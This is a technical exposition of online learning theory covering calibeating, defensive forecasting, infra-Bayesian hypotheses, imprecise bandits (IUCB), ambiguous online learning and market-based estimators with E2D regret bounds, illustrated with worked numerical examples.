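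Expertise and calibration can also come from different people. Suppose an expert announces 80 per cent before every rainy day and 20 per cent before every dry day. The expert's Brier score is 0.04, all of it due to poor calibration. A learner who knows nothing about weather can check how often it has rained after the expert said "80 per cent", find that it always has, and forecast 100 per cent instead. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating" and prove that a deterministic learner can calibeat any forecaster. The learner's Brier score is eventually about as low as the expert's refinement score, which is the part of the expert's Brier score not due to poor calibration.

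Vovk answers the objection by making the test more demanding. A kernel can compare the data available before each forecast, such as air pressure or the date, as well as the forecasts themselves. Forecaster then has to correct errors separately on days with different data, and a forecaster who does this has good resolution. For the alternating weather, let the kernel equal 1 when two days are both odd or both even, and 0 otherwise. Forecaster announces 0.5 on day 1 and it rains, which leaves an error of 0.5 for odd days. Forecaster announces 0.5 again on day 2 and it stays dry, which leaves an error of −0.5 for even days. From then on, S is positive on every odd day and negative on every even day, so Forecaster alternates between 1 and 0 and makes no further errors. However, whoever chose the kernel had to suspect that odd and even days might differ.

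Calibration and resolution together are enough for good decisions. Vovk, in *Defensive prediction with expert advice*, considers a learner who treats each forecast as the true probability and plays the best act for it. In the A/B table (A loses 0 or 10, B loses 6 or 7), let p be the forecast probability of state 2. The learner then plays A when p is below 2/3 and B when it is above. The argument compares this learner with any rule that chooses acts from the data:

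1. Let y be 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. The actual loss differs from the loss expected under the forecast by 10(y − p) for A and by y − p for B. Since the learner's act depends only on p, calibration keeps the sum of these differences small.
2. Under the forecasts, no rule has a smaller expected loss than the learner, who chose the best act each time.
3. The rival rule's act depends only on the data, so resolution keeps its actual total close to its expected total.

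The learner's total loss therefore exceeds the rival's by at most an amount of order √T. The rival must vary smoothly with the data, for example by changing its probability of playing A gradually as the air pressure rises. In step 1, the weight on y − p jumps from 10 to 1 at p = 2/3, which a continuous test does not allow. In Vovk's solution, the algorithm supplies a second number when the forecast is exactly 2/3, and the learner uses it as the probability of choosing one act over the other. The learner needs no data to compete only with a fixed act.

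Perdomo and Recht claim less for defensive forecasts, which in their view correct past mistakes and have nothing to do with foreseeing the future. After the fact, one can treat the outcomes as if they had been drawn with the announced probabilities, but only for the chosen tests. In their starkest example, a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the day's maximum stays below it on 90 per cent of days. The forecaster announces a thousand degrees on nine days out of ten and minus a thousand on the tenth, which meets the target without using any weather data. The forecaster would fail a test that examined the days with high and low forecasts separately.

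If prediction is possible, they write, "good prediction is merely a matter of diligent bookkeeping". Whether it is possible depends on the world. If the days are independent draws from one distribution, the same bookkeeping can predict new days. The learner can run the algorithm on n past days, pick one of those days at random and use the forecasting rule the algorithm had on that day. On a new day, this rule's expected loss exceeds the best expert's by at most the regret bound divided by n. With ten experts, squared error and 1,000 past days, the difference is at most about 0.001.

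## What does an infra-Bayesian learner assume, and what is it measured against?

An infra-Bayesian learner assumes that nature obeys one of a list of laws, each of which may leave most of nature's behaviour unspecified. This assumes less than ordinary Bayesian learning, where some hypothesis must give the right probability for everything, and more than prediction with expert advice, where nature may do anything. The learner is measured against the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known from the start which law nature obeys.

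### A world too large to be a hypothesis

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as part of AI alignment research. They published the first full account in August 2020, with Appel writing as Diffractor. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the failure of realizability. A learner is part of a world that contains things more complex than itself, so no hypothesis it can compute with describes the world exactly. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

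A false hypothesis is not always a useful approximation. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of a learner who believes that a sequence comes from a coin of unknown bias and so forecasts by Laplace's rule. The actual sequence is 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that has just come up, but the next run consists entirely of the other side. The learner's regret under log loss is still at most ln(T + 1), but only because no constant forecast does well on this sequence.

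An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe one regularity and leave the rest open. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is the set of all probability distributions under which that is true. A learner who adopts it predicts those bits and makes no prediction about the others. Bayesians can sometimes learn such rules too. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that an idealized Bayesian whose hypotheses are all computable sequences learns to predict the zeros, even if the other bits follow no computable pattern. The proof was difficult, and when the essay appeared in 2023 nobody knew whether the result holds if every second bit is only usually 0.

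Sets of distributions also lead to different decisions. Suppose the answers to two yes-or-no questions are independent fair coin tosses. A questioner who can predict how a bettor would answer each question chooses which one to ask. The bettor wins 1.10 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. In three cases out of four, the bettor would get at least one question wrong, and the questioner asks a question the bettor would get wrong. A bettor who always bets therefore averages 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

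Yet a bettor with a single probability distribution never declines. If "yes" has probability p, the better of the two bets has an expected gain of 2.1 × max(p, 1 − p) − 1, which is at least 0.05. A Bayesian would decline only if they believed that the right answer depends on the bet they are about to make. An infra-Bayesian bettor instead uses a credal set that covers every way the questioner's choice might depend on the answers. For every betting plan, some distribution in this set gives a negative expected gain, while declining always gives 0.

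The argument requires that the bettor cannot randomize, because a bettor who chose an answer by tossing a coin the questioner cannot predict would gain 0.05 on average. Diffractor and Vanessa use deterministic learners because a random number generator is also part of the world and may be biased or open to inspection.

Guarding against the worst case complicates learning from observations. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the learner sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". One of two laws determines its reward. Under the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, and after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

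| Plan | Expected reward, first law | Expected reward, second law | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. But if the coin lands heads and the learner considers only what can still happen, either word earns 1 under one law and 0 under the other, so the learner has no reason to keep to the plan. To choose correctly, the learner must remember that saying "tails" after tails contributed 0.5 to the expected reward under the first law and 0.25 under the second. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore store, next to each distribution, the expected reward from the branches that did not occur. The repeated problems below do not need this record, because each hypothesis limits nature in the same way in every round.

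### Maximin regret

For repeated decisions, Appel and Kosoy call a hypothesis a model. A model M assigns to each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over what the learner may observe. In every round, nature draws the observation o from a distribution in M(a). It may choose a new distribution each time, knowing the entire past. The learner's reward r(a, o) lies between 0 and 1. Under model M, action a guarantees an expected reward of

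f_M(a) = min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[r(a, o)].

Let θ be nature's strategy, and call it consistent with M if it always picks a distribution from M(a) when the learner takes action a. The maximin regret of a learner π over T rounds is

REG(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of { T × max over a of f_M(a) − E[Σ r(a_t, o_t)] }.

For example, suppose that under M, action A succeeds with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 and action B with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and that a success is worth 1. The best guarantee is B's 0.5 per round, so the comparator over 10,000 rounds is 5,000. Always playing B has a maximin regret of zero, even if A would have succeeded 90 per cent of the time and earned 9,000.

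However, more than one model can be true at once. Suppose the learner's class also contains a model under which A succeeds with a probability of at least 0.8 and B may do anything. If A's actual success rate is always 0.9 and B's is 0.55, both models are true. A learner with low maximin regret under every model in the class must then earn nearly 8,000. If the class also contains a model that gives the exact probabilities, so that each of its credal sets has one member, the learner must earn nearly 9,000. A large class therefore lets the learner earn more when nature is not hostile.

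Nature can try to mislead the learner by rewarding an action well at first. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains that when there are only a few actions, the learner can defend itself by usually playing the action with the best average so far and occasionally trying the others. Suppose nature lets A succeed 900 times in the first 1,000 rounds and 30 per cent of the time after that, while B's average is 0.5. The learner keeps playing A until its average falls to 0.5, which takes about 2,000 more rounds. By then, the learner has succeeded about 1,500 times in 3,000 rounds, which is what B guarantees.

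The same two actions show how the three kinds of assumption differ. Under a single true distribution, A has a fixed chance of success, which the learner can estimate once and for all. With no assumption, past successes don't indicate A's next result, and the learner can only be compared with what the actions earned. Under a true partial model, B's guarantee of 0.5 holds in every future round, although the success rates may drift or respond to the learner. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot, which could use ordinary distributions for objects and sets of distributions for people, whose behaviour may depend on their earlier encounters with it.

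Another way to handle false hypotheses is to let the regret bound grow in proportion to T times the distance between the real environment and the nearest hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy object that this usually requires an approximation that is good everywhere, and realistic approximations are poor in some places. A credal set can be wide where the learner knows little and narrow elsewhere, although wider sets give weaker guarantees.

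A learner can also have low maximin regret and still behave foolishly when the environment is more favourable than the worst case its models allow. The same essay illustrates this with a policy that does something harmful as long as the observations follow a certain pattern. In one version, a bad day adds a loss of 2 and touching a hot stove adds a loss of 1. Each of the learner's models gives only a range for the probability of a bad day. The learner touches the stove daily as long as good and bad days alternate, and stops permanently when the pattern breaks.

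If the range is 0 to 1, nature could make every day bad, so the best guarantee is a loss of 2 per day. When good and bad days alternate, the learner loses an average of 1 per day to the weather and 1 to the stove, which is no worse. If the range is narrower, the days are unlikely to alternate for long enough to do much damage. The learner therefore has low maximin regret under every model, yet it burns its hand every day if the days do alternate. Adding the model "every second day is good" removes this fault, because the best guarantee under that model is a loss of 1 per day, and burning its hand adds 1 to the learner's loss each day the habit lasts. A good guarantee thus depends on having laws that explain most of the good things that happen, and the essay leaves open how large a class this would take.

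### Imprecise bandits and traffic lights

When there are only a few actions, an algorithm such as Exp3 already keeps maximin regret low. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy deals with infinitely many actions, or arms, and so needs structure that connects them. The credal sets have this structure, but the reward may still jump when the learner changes the action slightly, because nature may respond differently.

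Kosoy's main example is a city that sets its traffic lights once a day. In the simplest version, two roads lead out of a residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to a cinema, and a third road crosses both. The mean traffic on the crossing road and the mean number of leisure trips residents make are both unknown but constant. Residents divide their trips between the beach and the cinema in a way that nobody can predict and that may depend on the lights. A hypothesis specifies the two means, and its credal set contains every distribution of traffic with those means.

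If there are no queues, a driver who meets a light that is red for R seconds and green for G seconds waits R²/(2(R + G)) seconds on average. Suppose the mean traffic, as a fraction of a maximum, is 0.8 on the crossing road and 0.2 for leisure trips, and each light must last between 20 and 120 seconds. The best guarantee comes from setting the red light at both intersections to 40 seconds for leisure drivers and 20 seconds for crossing drivers. The total waiting time is then 8, however the residents divide their trips.

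Someone who knew that everyone would go to the cinema could reduce the total to 6.1 by stopping leisure drivers for 120 seconds on the beach road and 25 on the cinema road. But with those times, the total would rise to 15.0 if everyone went to the beach. Maximin regret compares the learner with the total of 8, which the city could guarantee if it knew the two means.

A stochastic bandit algorithm does not fit this problem because traffic has no fixed distribution for each setting of the lights. An adversarial one does not fit either, because there are infinitely many settings and drivers may change their behaviour abruptly at some threshold. Kosoy proves a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

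### Why the hypotheses are equations

In Kosoy's linear version, a hypothesis is a vector z. For each action, z determines linear equations, and the credal set contains the distributions that satisfy them. Kosoy remarks that hypotheses that only set a lower limit on the expected reward often lead to poor regret bounds.

For example, suppose actions and hypotheses are points on the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. Under hypothesis z, action x has an expected reward of at least x·z, so playing x = z guarantees an expected reward of 1. Nature picks z at random and gives a reward of 1/2 to every action for which x·z is at most 1/2. Only about one point in 20 million is close enough to z to earn more. In 10,000 rounds, the learner has at most a 0.05 per cent chance of finding such a point, so its regret is about 5,000. If the expected reward had to equal x·z, a hundred suitable actions would be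 enough to determine z, apart from noise.

This is why the learner in an imprecise bandit usually needs to observe more than its reward. In the traffic problem it observes the number of trips on each road, and the two equations concern these numbers. The reward still varies with nature's choices, but the learner has something stable to learn in the equations.

### Optimism with a credal set

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise upper confidence bound), chooses actions as if the most favourable hypothesis still compatible with the data were true. This principle, called optimism, is common in bandit algorithms.

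1. The learner keeps all hypotheses that the data have not ruled out.
2. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and plays the action that gives this guarantee.
3. It repeats the action as long as the average outcome stays close to what the selected hypothesis allows.
4. When the average strays too far to be explained by chance, the learner discards the hypotheses that do not fit and returns to step 2.

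The test uses the average outcome because nature may change its distribution every round. A credal set is convex, so any average of its distributions is also in the set.

The true hypothesis survives with high probability, so the selected one guarantees at least as much reward as the true one. If the average outcome after n rounds is within about c/√n of the allowed set, the average reward falls short of the guarantee by at most a similar amount. The total shortfall from repeating one action for n rounds is then at most about c√n. If the learner selects k hypotheses in turn over T rounds, the shortfalls add up to at most c√(kT). For example, the total over four periods of 2,500 rounds is at most 4 × 50c = 200c. The linear structure keeps k small because each failed prediction also rules out many other hypotheses, and this gives the √T rate up to logarithmic factors.

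The rate improves to logarithmic when there is a gap between the best guarantee and the others. Suppose there are finitely many hypotheses and their guarantees all differ by at least g. If the learner selects a false hypothesis, that hypothesis's guarantee is at least g above the true one. The learner's regret over the n rounds it keeps this hypothesis is then at most about c√n − gn, because a reward slightly below the inflated guarantee is still above the true one. This bound is at most c²/(4g) for any n. To keep the chance of a false alarm low, c² has to grow as ln T, so the total regret is of order (ln T)/g.

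### Two angles

The regret bound for linear hypotheses has the form

Z² × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT), up to logarithms,

where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of equations that each imposes. Neither the number of actions nor the number of possible outcomes appears. Appel and Kosoy later reduced Z² to Z, which lowers the bound tenfold for a ten-dimensional class. R and s have no counterpart in the classical theory of linear bandits.

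R is a generalized condition number, which measures how far an outcome can be from satisfying all the equations at once when it nearly satisfies each one. For example, if two lines cross at an angle of one degree, a point can be less than 0.01 from both lines but 1 away from their intersection. Similarly, if a hypothesis imposes two nearly identical equations, the data can seem to fit the hypothesis while the reward is well below what it guarantees.

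The generalized sine, s, describes the angle between the equations and the boundary set by the requirement that no probability be negative. With three outcomes, the possible distributions form a triangle, and an equation defines a line through it. If the line meets a side of the triangle at a very small angle, a point in the triangle can be close to the line but far from the part of the line inside the triangle.

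Kosoy also proved lower bounds that involve these parameters. The problem with 100 dimensions shows why regret must depend on the sine. Add a rare third outcome, an alarm, to success and failure, and require that

P(alarm) = s × (P(success) − x·z).

Since P(alarm) cannot be negative, P(success) must be at least x·z. If s is one in a million and nature again lets actions succeed half of the time, the chance of any alarm in 10,000 rounds is at most 1.5 per cent. Without an alarm, the equation gives the learner no more information than the inequality did, and regret is again about 5,000.

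Equations about conditional probabilities avoid such small angles, according to Kosoy's post *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (2024). Suppose a patient who has symptom B also has symptom C with probability 0.3, while the chance of B is unpredictable. Moving probability between "B with C" and "B without C" can correct a distribution that violates this rule. The shift needed is no larger than the violation and never makes a probability negative. Kosoy applies such rules to the example of a doctor who adjusts doses every month, where one of the symptoms is poorly understood.

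The post presents the bounds as evidence that infra-Bayesian learning need not require impossible amounts of data. But Kosoy notes that the robust version still lacks a computationally efficient algorithm, probably because nobody has worked one out yet.

### Predicting what may happen

Set-valued hypotheses are useful for prediction even without probabilities or rewards. For example, physics limits where a car can be one second from now, but the driver chooses among the possible positions. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that must predict the set of possibilities.

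In each round, nature presents a question x, the learner predicts a set α of labels, and nature reveals one label y. The true hypothesis h* allows a set of labels h*(x), and y always belongs to it. The prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x).

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if α does not contain y, and an underconfidence mistake if α contains a label that h* rules out. Counting underconfidence mistakes keeps the learner from doing well by always predicting every label. The learner does not have to predict every label in h*(x), because nature may never use some of them. It never sees h*(x), so it may not notice its underconfidence mistakes.

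For example, suppose that exactly one machine in a large factory never fails, while the others may work or fail on any occasion. In each round nature names a machine, and the learner predicts either "works" or "works or fails". Predicting "works or fails" is a mistake only if the machine is the reliable one, and predicting "works" is a mistake only if the machine fails.

If there are n machines, the learner can predict "works" for every machine that has not yet failed. Each mistake exposes one unreliable machine, so the learner makes at most n − 1 mistakes. With infinitely many machines, nature could make a new machine fail in every round, so this strategy would always be wrong. Always making the cautious prediction is no better, since nature could keep naming the reliable machine.

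The learner can instead be cautious about each machine until it has worked 99 times, and then predict "works" until it fails. It makes at most 99 mistakes on the reliable machine. Nature can cause an overconfidence mistake only after a machine has worked 99 times, so each one takes 100 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds there can be at most 100 of these, which makes at most 199 mistakes in total.

Nature can force any deterministic learner to make 100 mistakes. It names the same machine repeatedly and lets it work until the learner predicts "works", then makes it fail and moves on to a new machine. If the learner predicts "fails" 100 times for one machine, that machine may be the reliable one, and all 100 predictions were mistakes. Otherwise, each machine produces a mistake within 100 rounds, so 100 machines produce 100 mistakes within 10,000 rounds.

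Kosoy proves that, when the number of labels is finite, every class of hypotheses follows one of three patterns.

| Mistakes nature can force in N rounds | Condition on the class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A constant number | Finite ambiguous Littlestone dimension | Finitely many machines |
| About √N, up to logarithms | Infinite ambiguous dimension, finite ordinary one | Infinitely many machines |
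| N | Infinite ordinary Littlestone dimension | Safe-dose thresholds |

The ordinary Littlestone dimension here treats each set of labels as a single label, which nature reveals in full. It is only 1 for the machines, because a learner who saw the full sets would recognize the reliable machine the first time it appeared. The ambiguous dimension is defined using trees in which nature reveals only one member of the set, and Kosoy proves that it equals the largest number of mistakes nature can force.

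Even when this number is constant, it can be much larger than in ordinary online learning. If each of 1,024 hypotheses allows only one label per question and one of them is always right, the learner can limit itself to 10 mistakes. With 1,024 machines, nature can force 1,023 mistakes, although this may take about a million rounds.

The three patterns also occur in apple tasting, an older problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. A confident prediction for a machine is like a bite, since nature must either let it stand or reveal a failure. After a cautious prediction, nature can let the machine work, which reveals nothing because every hypothesis allows it. Kosoy shows that this translation turns any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with exactly the same best mistake bound for deterministic learners.

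All these bounds assume that one hypothesis allows every label nature reveals. In a factory with finitely many machines, for example, the bounds would no longer apply once every machine had failed at least once. Kosoy reports that preliminary attempts to remove the assumption by the usual methods did not work.

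## How does a prediction market yield infra-Bayesian regret bounds?

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay 1 if an event happens, and a ticket's price serves as a forecast of the event's probability. A learner can simulate such a market, with one imaginary bettor for each set-valued model on its list, and set the prices so that the bettors as a group never gain. A bettor whose model is true makes money whenever the prices contradict that model. Since no bettor can own more than the total money in the market, the prices cannot contradict a true model for long. A further rule turns the prices into actions with low maximin regret. Unlike IUCB, which needs linear hypotheses, this method works with any finite list of models.

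### Gamblers who know part of the truth

Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) used a market only for prediction, three years before the first full account of infra-Bayesianism. An incomplete model, like the later infra-Bayesian hypotheses, is a convex set of distributions, in this case over infinite sequences of observations. In the main example, a sequence of bits numbered from 0, each odd-numbered bit copies the bit before it, and the even-numbered bits may follow any pattern or none.

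Kosoy proves that for any finite or countably infinite list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that nature satisfies. In the example, the forecast probability that the next odd-numbered bit will be a copy tends to 1 however the even-numbered bits behave, and so does the forecast probability of a copy fifty pairs later. The theorem also covers a model under which every second bit is 0 with probability 0.9, the kind of case that was still open for the idealized Bayesian in 2023.

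If the forecaster had to predict only the next bit, a sleeping expert that predicts only the odd-numbered bits would be enough. But an incomplete model can also restrict what happens in a round without giving its full distribution. For example, it may require the next number from 0 to 3 to be odd. Or it may require each of three possible readings to have a probability of at least 0.1, which is true of any process observed through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30 per cent of the time.

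A simplified market with two gamblers shows how prices adjust to the data. The first gambler bets that every odd-numbered bit will be a copy and stays out of the market in the other rounds. The second bets as if each bit were a fair coin toss. Each starts with half of the money. The price of "copy" is the average of their probabilities, 1 and 1/2, weighted by their money, so the first price is 0.75. If the bit is a copy, the first gambler's money grows by a factor of 1/0.75, to two thirds of the total, and the next price is 0.83. After ten copies the price is 0.9995.

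The general proof has four steps:

1. If the forecast lies outside a model's convex set, a plane separates the two. The plane gives a payoff whose expected value under every distribution in the set is higher than its price, and the model's gambler buys it.
2. Add up the bets of all the gamblers, with suitable weights. By a fixed-point theorem, some forecast makes this combined bet impossible to win, whatever nature does next.
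3. Each gambler has a fixed budget, so the others can lose only a limited amount in total. No single gambler can therefore win more than a limited amount.
4. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model, its gambler would win without limit.

Bets about the distant future take a long time to settle. To avoid running out of money in the meantime, a gambler makes a new bet only when the earlier ones are nearly settled.

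Kosoy acknowledges two sources for the method. Step 2 extends defensive forecasting from the probability of a single bit to a distribution over the whole future. The market comes from logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A ticket on such a statement pays 1 if it is true. The traders are computer programs, and the prices prevent any efficient program from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose each ticket pays 1 if a particular remote digit of π is 7. If no efficient program can find a pattern in those digits, the prices settle near 1/10 long before anyone computes the digits. Kosoy replaces the mathematical statements with random observations and renames the market "forecaster" and the traders "gamblers".

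The theorem says nothing about how fast the forecasts converge, and the forecaster takes no actions.

### One bettor for each model

Appel and Kosoy provide a rate and also account for the learner's actions. They credit all three earlier methods for the idea of their Robust Universal Estimator, a market that has separate prices for each action the learner might take. For each action a, the estimator outputs a distribution μ over the observations that could follow. Each model M has a bettor, who believes that nature will choose a distribution from the credal set M(a). The bettors' money always adds up to 1.

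The size of a bet depends on how far the forecast is from the credal set. Appel and Kosoy measure this by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(μ, ν) = 1 − Σ √(μ(o)ν(o)), added up over all observations o,

which is 0 if μ and ν are the same and 1 if they have no observation in common. Let ν be the member of M(a) closest to the forecast μ. When the learner takes action a and observes o, the bettor's money is multiplied by

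√(ν(o)/μ(o)) + D²(μ, ν).

This is a fair bet at the market's odds, because the first term has expected value 1 − D² under μ. If the forecast already lies in the credal set, then ν = μ and the factor is always 1, so the bettor stakes nothing.

The market's forecast minimizes the bettors' average value of 2D², weighted by their money. If the forecast moved slightly away from certainty that o will happen, this average would change at a rate equal to the bettors' combined gain if o does happen. At the minimum, this rate is zero for every o, so the bettors' total money stays the same whatever the learner observes.

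For example, suppose an action has a success rate of at least 80 per cent under one model and at most 40 per cent under another. If the two models' bettors have equal amounts of money, the market's forecast probability of success is 0.61.

| | Money of "at least 80%" | Money of "at most 40%" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After a success | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| After a failure | 0.37 | 0.63 |

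There are two more bettors. One believes that all observations are equally likely and has a tiny amount of money, which merely keeps every forecast probability above zero. The other is a pessimist, who always bets that the reward will be lower than forecast. The pessimist's money is multiplied by

1 + κ × (forecast reward − actual reward), where κ = √(ln 2/T),

so for 10,000 rounds κ is 0.0083. In choosing the forecast, the market gives the pessimist's money a term of κ times the forecast reward, in place of a distance.

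### Why accuracy is not enough

Appel and Kosoy use a small example to explain why a pessimist is needed. A true model guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some action, and the action always gives 0.8. A forecaster who keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the model, so the model's bettor never bets against the forecasts. But over 10,000 rounds the forecasts overstate the total reward by 1,000, and a learner who relied on them could keep choosing this action over a better one. This could not happen if each model gave a single distribution, because a forecast close to the true distribution also predicts nearly the right reward.

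The pessimist pushes the forecast towards the lowest reward the models allow. Without the pessimist, the bettor for "at least 80 per cent" would let the market forecast anything from 0.8 to 1. If the pessimist and this bettor each have half of the money, the market forecasts 0.797.

The market therefore has two guarantees. Inaccuracy is the total over all rounds of the expected squared distance between the forecast and a true model's credal set. Optimism is the total amount by which forecast rewards exceed expected actual rewards. With N models, each of the following bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

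- inaccuracy ≤ ln(2N/δ)
- optimism ≤ √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

For 100 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, inaccuracy is at most about 9.9 and optimism at most about 470.

With these numbers, the first bound comes about as follows:

1. The models' bettors share half of the money equally at the start, so a true model's bettor has 1/200. This bettor can never own more than 1, so the product of all its multipliers is at most 200.
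2. Let d be the expected squared distance in a round from the forecast to the true model's set. The expected value of 1 divided by the multiplier is then at most 1 − d. This holds for whichever member of the set nature uses, because the member closest to the forecast is the least favourable to the bettor.
3. In each round, divide 1 by the multiplier and then by 1 − d. The running product of these numbers is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, it ever exceeds 100 with probability at most 0.01.
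4. If it doesn't, taking logarithms and using −ln(1 − d) ≥ d shows that the d's add up to at most ln 200 + ln 100 ≈ 9.9.

A forecast of 50 per cent has a squared distance of 0.051 from "at least 80 per cent". If that model is true and the learner takes the action in every round, the market can make this forecast in at most about 190 of the 10,000 rounds.

To bound the optimism, note that the pessimist starts with almost half of the money and so can at most double it. Let x be the forecast reward minus the actual reward in a round. Then the sum of ln(1 + κx) is at most ln 2, and since ln(1 + y) ≥ y − y² for small y, the sum of x is at most (ln 2)/κ + κT. The chosen κ makes this bound 2√(T ln 2), or 167. The other 303 allows for bad luck, which can push the actual rewards below their expected values.

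A simpler estimator could do much worse. Suppose the forecast is the average of past rewards, and the reward is 1 in each of the first 5,000 rounds and 0 afterwards. Over the next 5,000 rounds, the forecast falls only from 1 to 1/2, and optimism reaches about 3,470.

### How much should the learner explore?

The learner also needs a rule for choosing actions, because if it always takes the action with the highest forecast reward, it may never find out that the forecast for another action is wrong. In 2021 Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how well a learner can balance earning a reward now against testing its models. Appel and Kosoy adapt it to credal sets.

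Suppose the learner has a forecast for each action and must choose probabilities p for the actions. Write G(M) for the best reward that model M guarantees, R(p) for the expected reward according to the forecasts, and d(M, p) for the expected squared distance from the forecasts to M. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient of these forecasts is

min over p of max over w of Σ w(M) × [G(M) − R(p)], subject to Σ w(M) × d(M, p) ≤ ε².

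The weights w(M) are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. A model that the learner's actions can hardly distinguish from the forecasts may have full weight, so the learner must earn nearly as much as that model guarantees. A model that conflicts with the forecasts can have only a small weight, since the learner's actions will soon show whether the model or the forecasts are wrong. For example, a model at twice the permitted squared distance can have weight at most 1/2. An older version of the coefficient excludes such models, and Appel and Kosoy could not derive a regret guarantee for them from it. The coefficient of the whole problem, dec(ε), is the largest value over all forecasts.

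For example, suppose the market forecasts success rates of 0.5 for action A and 0.4 for action B, and a success is worth 1. Under one model, A succeeds half the time and B's outcomes are unconstrained. Under the other, B succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time and A's outcomes are unconstrained. Let ε be 0.0315.

| Chance of playing B | Value of the worst weights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 |
| 16% | 0.032 |
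| 100% | 0.103 |

A learner who never plays B learns nothing about the second model, which may therefore have full weight, but always playing B gives up 0.1 per round if the first model is right. The best compromise is to try B in about one round out of six. The squared distance between the forecast for B and the second model is 0.155, so this policy adds 0.025 to that model's inaccuracy in each round. If the forecasts stay the same, the model's total inaccuracy reaches 9.9 after about 400 rounds, and the learner can drop it and play only A. By then, the learner has tried B about 64 times and given up about 6 in total.

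### Estimations to Decisions

The algorithm that applies this rule in every round is called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. We write β for the bound on inaccuracy and α for the bound on optimism, and set ε = √(β/T).

1. The market announces its forecasts.
2. The learner finds the action probabilities that minimize the fuzzy coefficient for these forecasts, considering only the models it still keeps.
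3. It draws an action, observes the result, and settles the bets.
4. It drops every model whose inaccuracy so far exceeds β.

Appel and Kosoy prove that the maximin regret under every model on the list is at most

2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

The proof splits the shortfall in each round into two parts. Let M be a true model with best guarantee G.

1. G minus the actual reward equals G minus the forecast reward, plus the forecast reward minus the actual reward. Over all rounds, the second difference adds up to at most α in expectation given each round's past.
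2. Let d be the squared distance from the forecasts to M in one round. If d ≤ ε², M may have full weight, so G exceeds the forecast reward by at most dec(ε). If d is larger, M may have a weight of ε²/d, and the excess is at most (d/ε²) × dec(ε).
3. In either case, the excess is at most (1 + d/ε²) × dec(ε). The d's add up to at most β, which equals Tε², so the total excess is at most 2T × dec(ε).
4. The bounds on inaccuracy and optimism each fail with probability at most δ. A failure costs at most T, which adds 2Tδ.

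With 100 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.0315. If dec(ε) equals ε, the three terms are 629, 470 and 200, so the learner falls short of the best guarantee by at most 0.13 per round on average. When dec(ε) is proportional to ε, the first term grows as √(βT). The total then stays at order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if δ is chosen smaller for longer games.

Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on regret, but there is a gap between it and the upper bound, so it doesn't settle whether the upper bound is the best possible. The table ignores logarithms and the difficulty of estimation.

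| dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to | E2D guarantees regret of order | Every learner may have regret of order |
|---|---|---|
| ε | √T | (theorem does not apply) |
| √ε | T^(3/4) | √T |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The two regret bounds do settle the coarser question of whether regret can be of order T^q for some q below 1. E2D achieves this if dec(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimator's two bounds grow no faster than T^p for some p below 1. No learner can achieve it if dec(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

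### Infinite lists and linear bandits

The market needs a finite list of models, but many problems have infinitely many. As with infinite classes of experts, one can choose finitely many models so that every other model lies within a small distance r of a chosen one. When hypotheses are single distributions, the chosen neighbour of the true hypothesis is slightly false. Appel and Kosoy avoid this by enlarging each chosen model's credal sets to include every distribution within distance r. If a model is true, its enlarged neighbour is also true, so that neighbour's bettor can safely bet on it. With N enlarged models, inaccuracy is at most 2 ln(2N/δ) + 8Tr², and the bound on optimism does not change.

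This is how they reduced the factor Z² in Kosoy's bound for linear hypotheses to Z, the dimension of the hypothesis space. The logarithm of N is proportional to Z, so β is of order Z, up to a factor of ln T. They also show that dec(ε) is at most

16 × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WZ) × ε ln(1/ε),

where W is the number of equations, and R and s are the condition number and the sine from Kosoy's bound. Setting ε = √(β/T) and multiplying by T gives Z × (1/s + 1) × R × √(WT), up to logarithms. The dependence on Z is now the same as for classical linear bandits. The actions and observations must form finite sets, which may be of any size.

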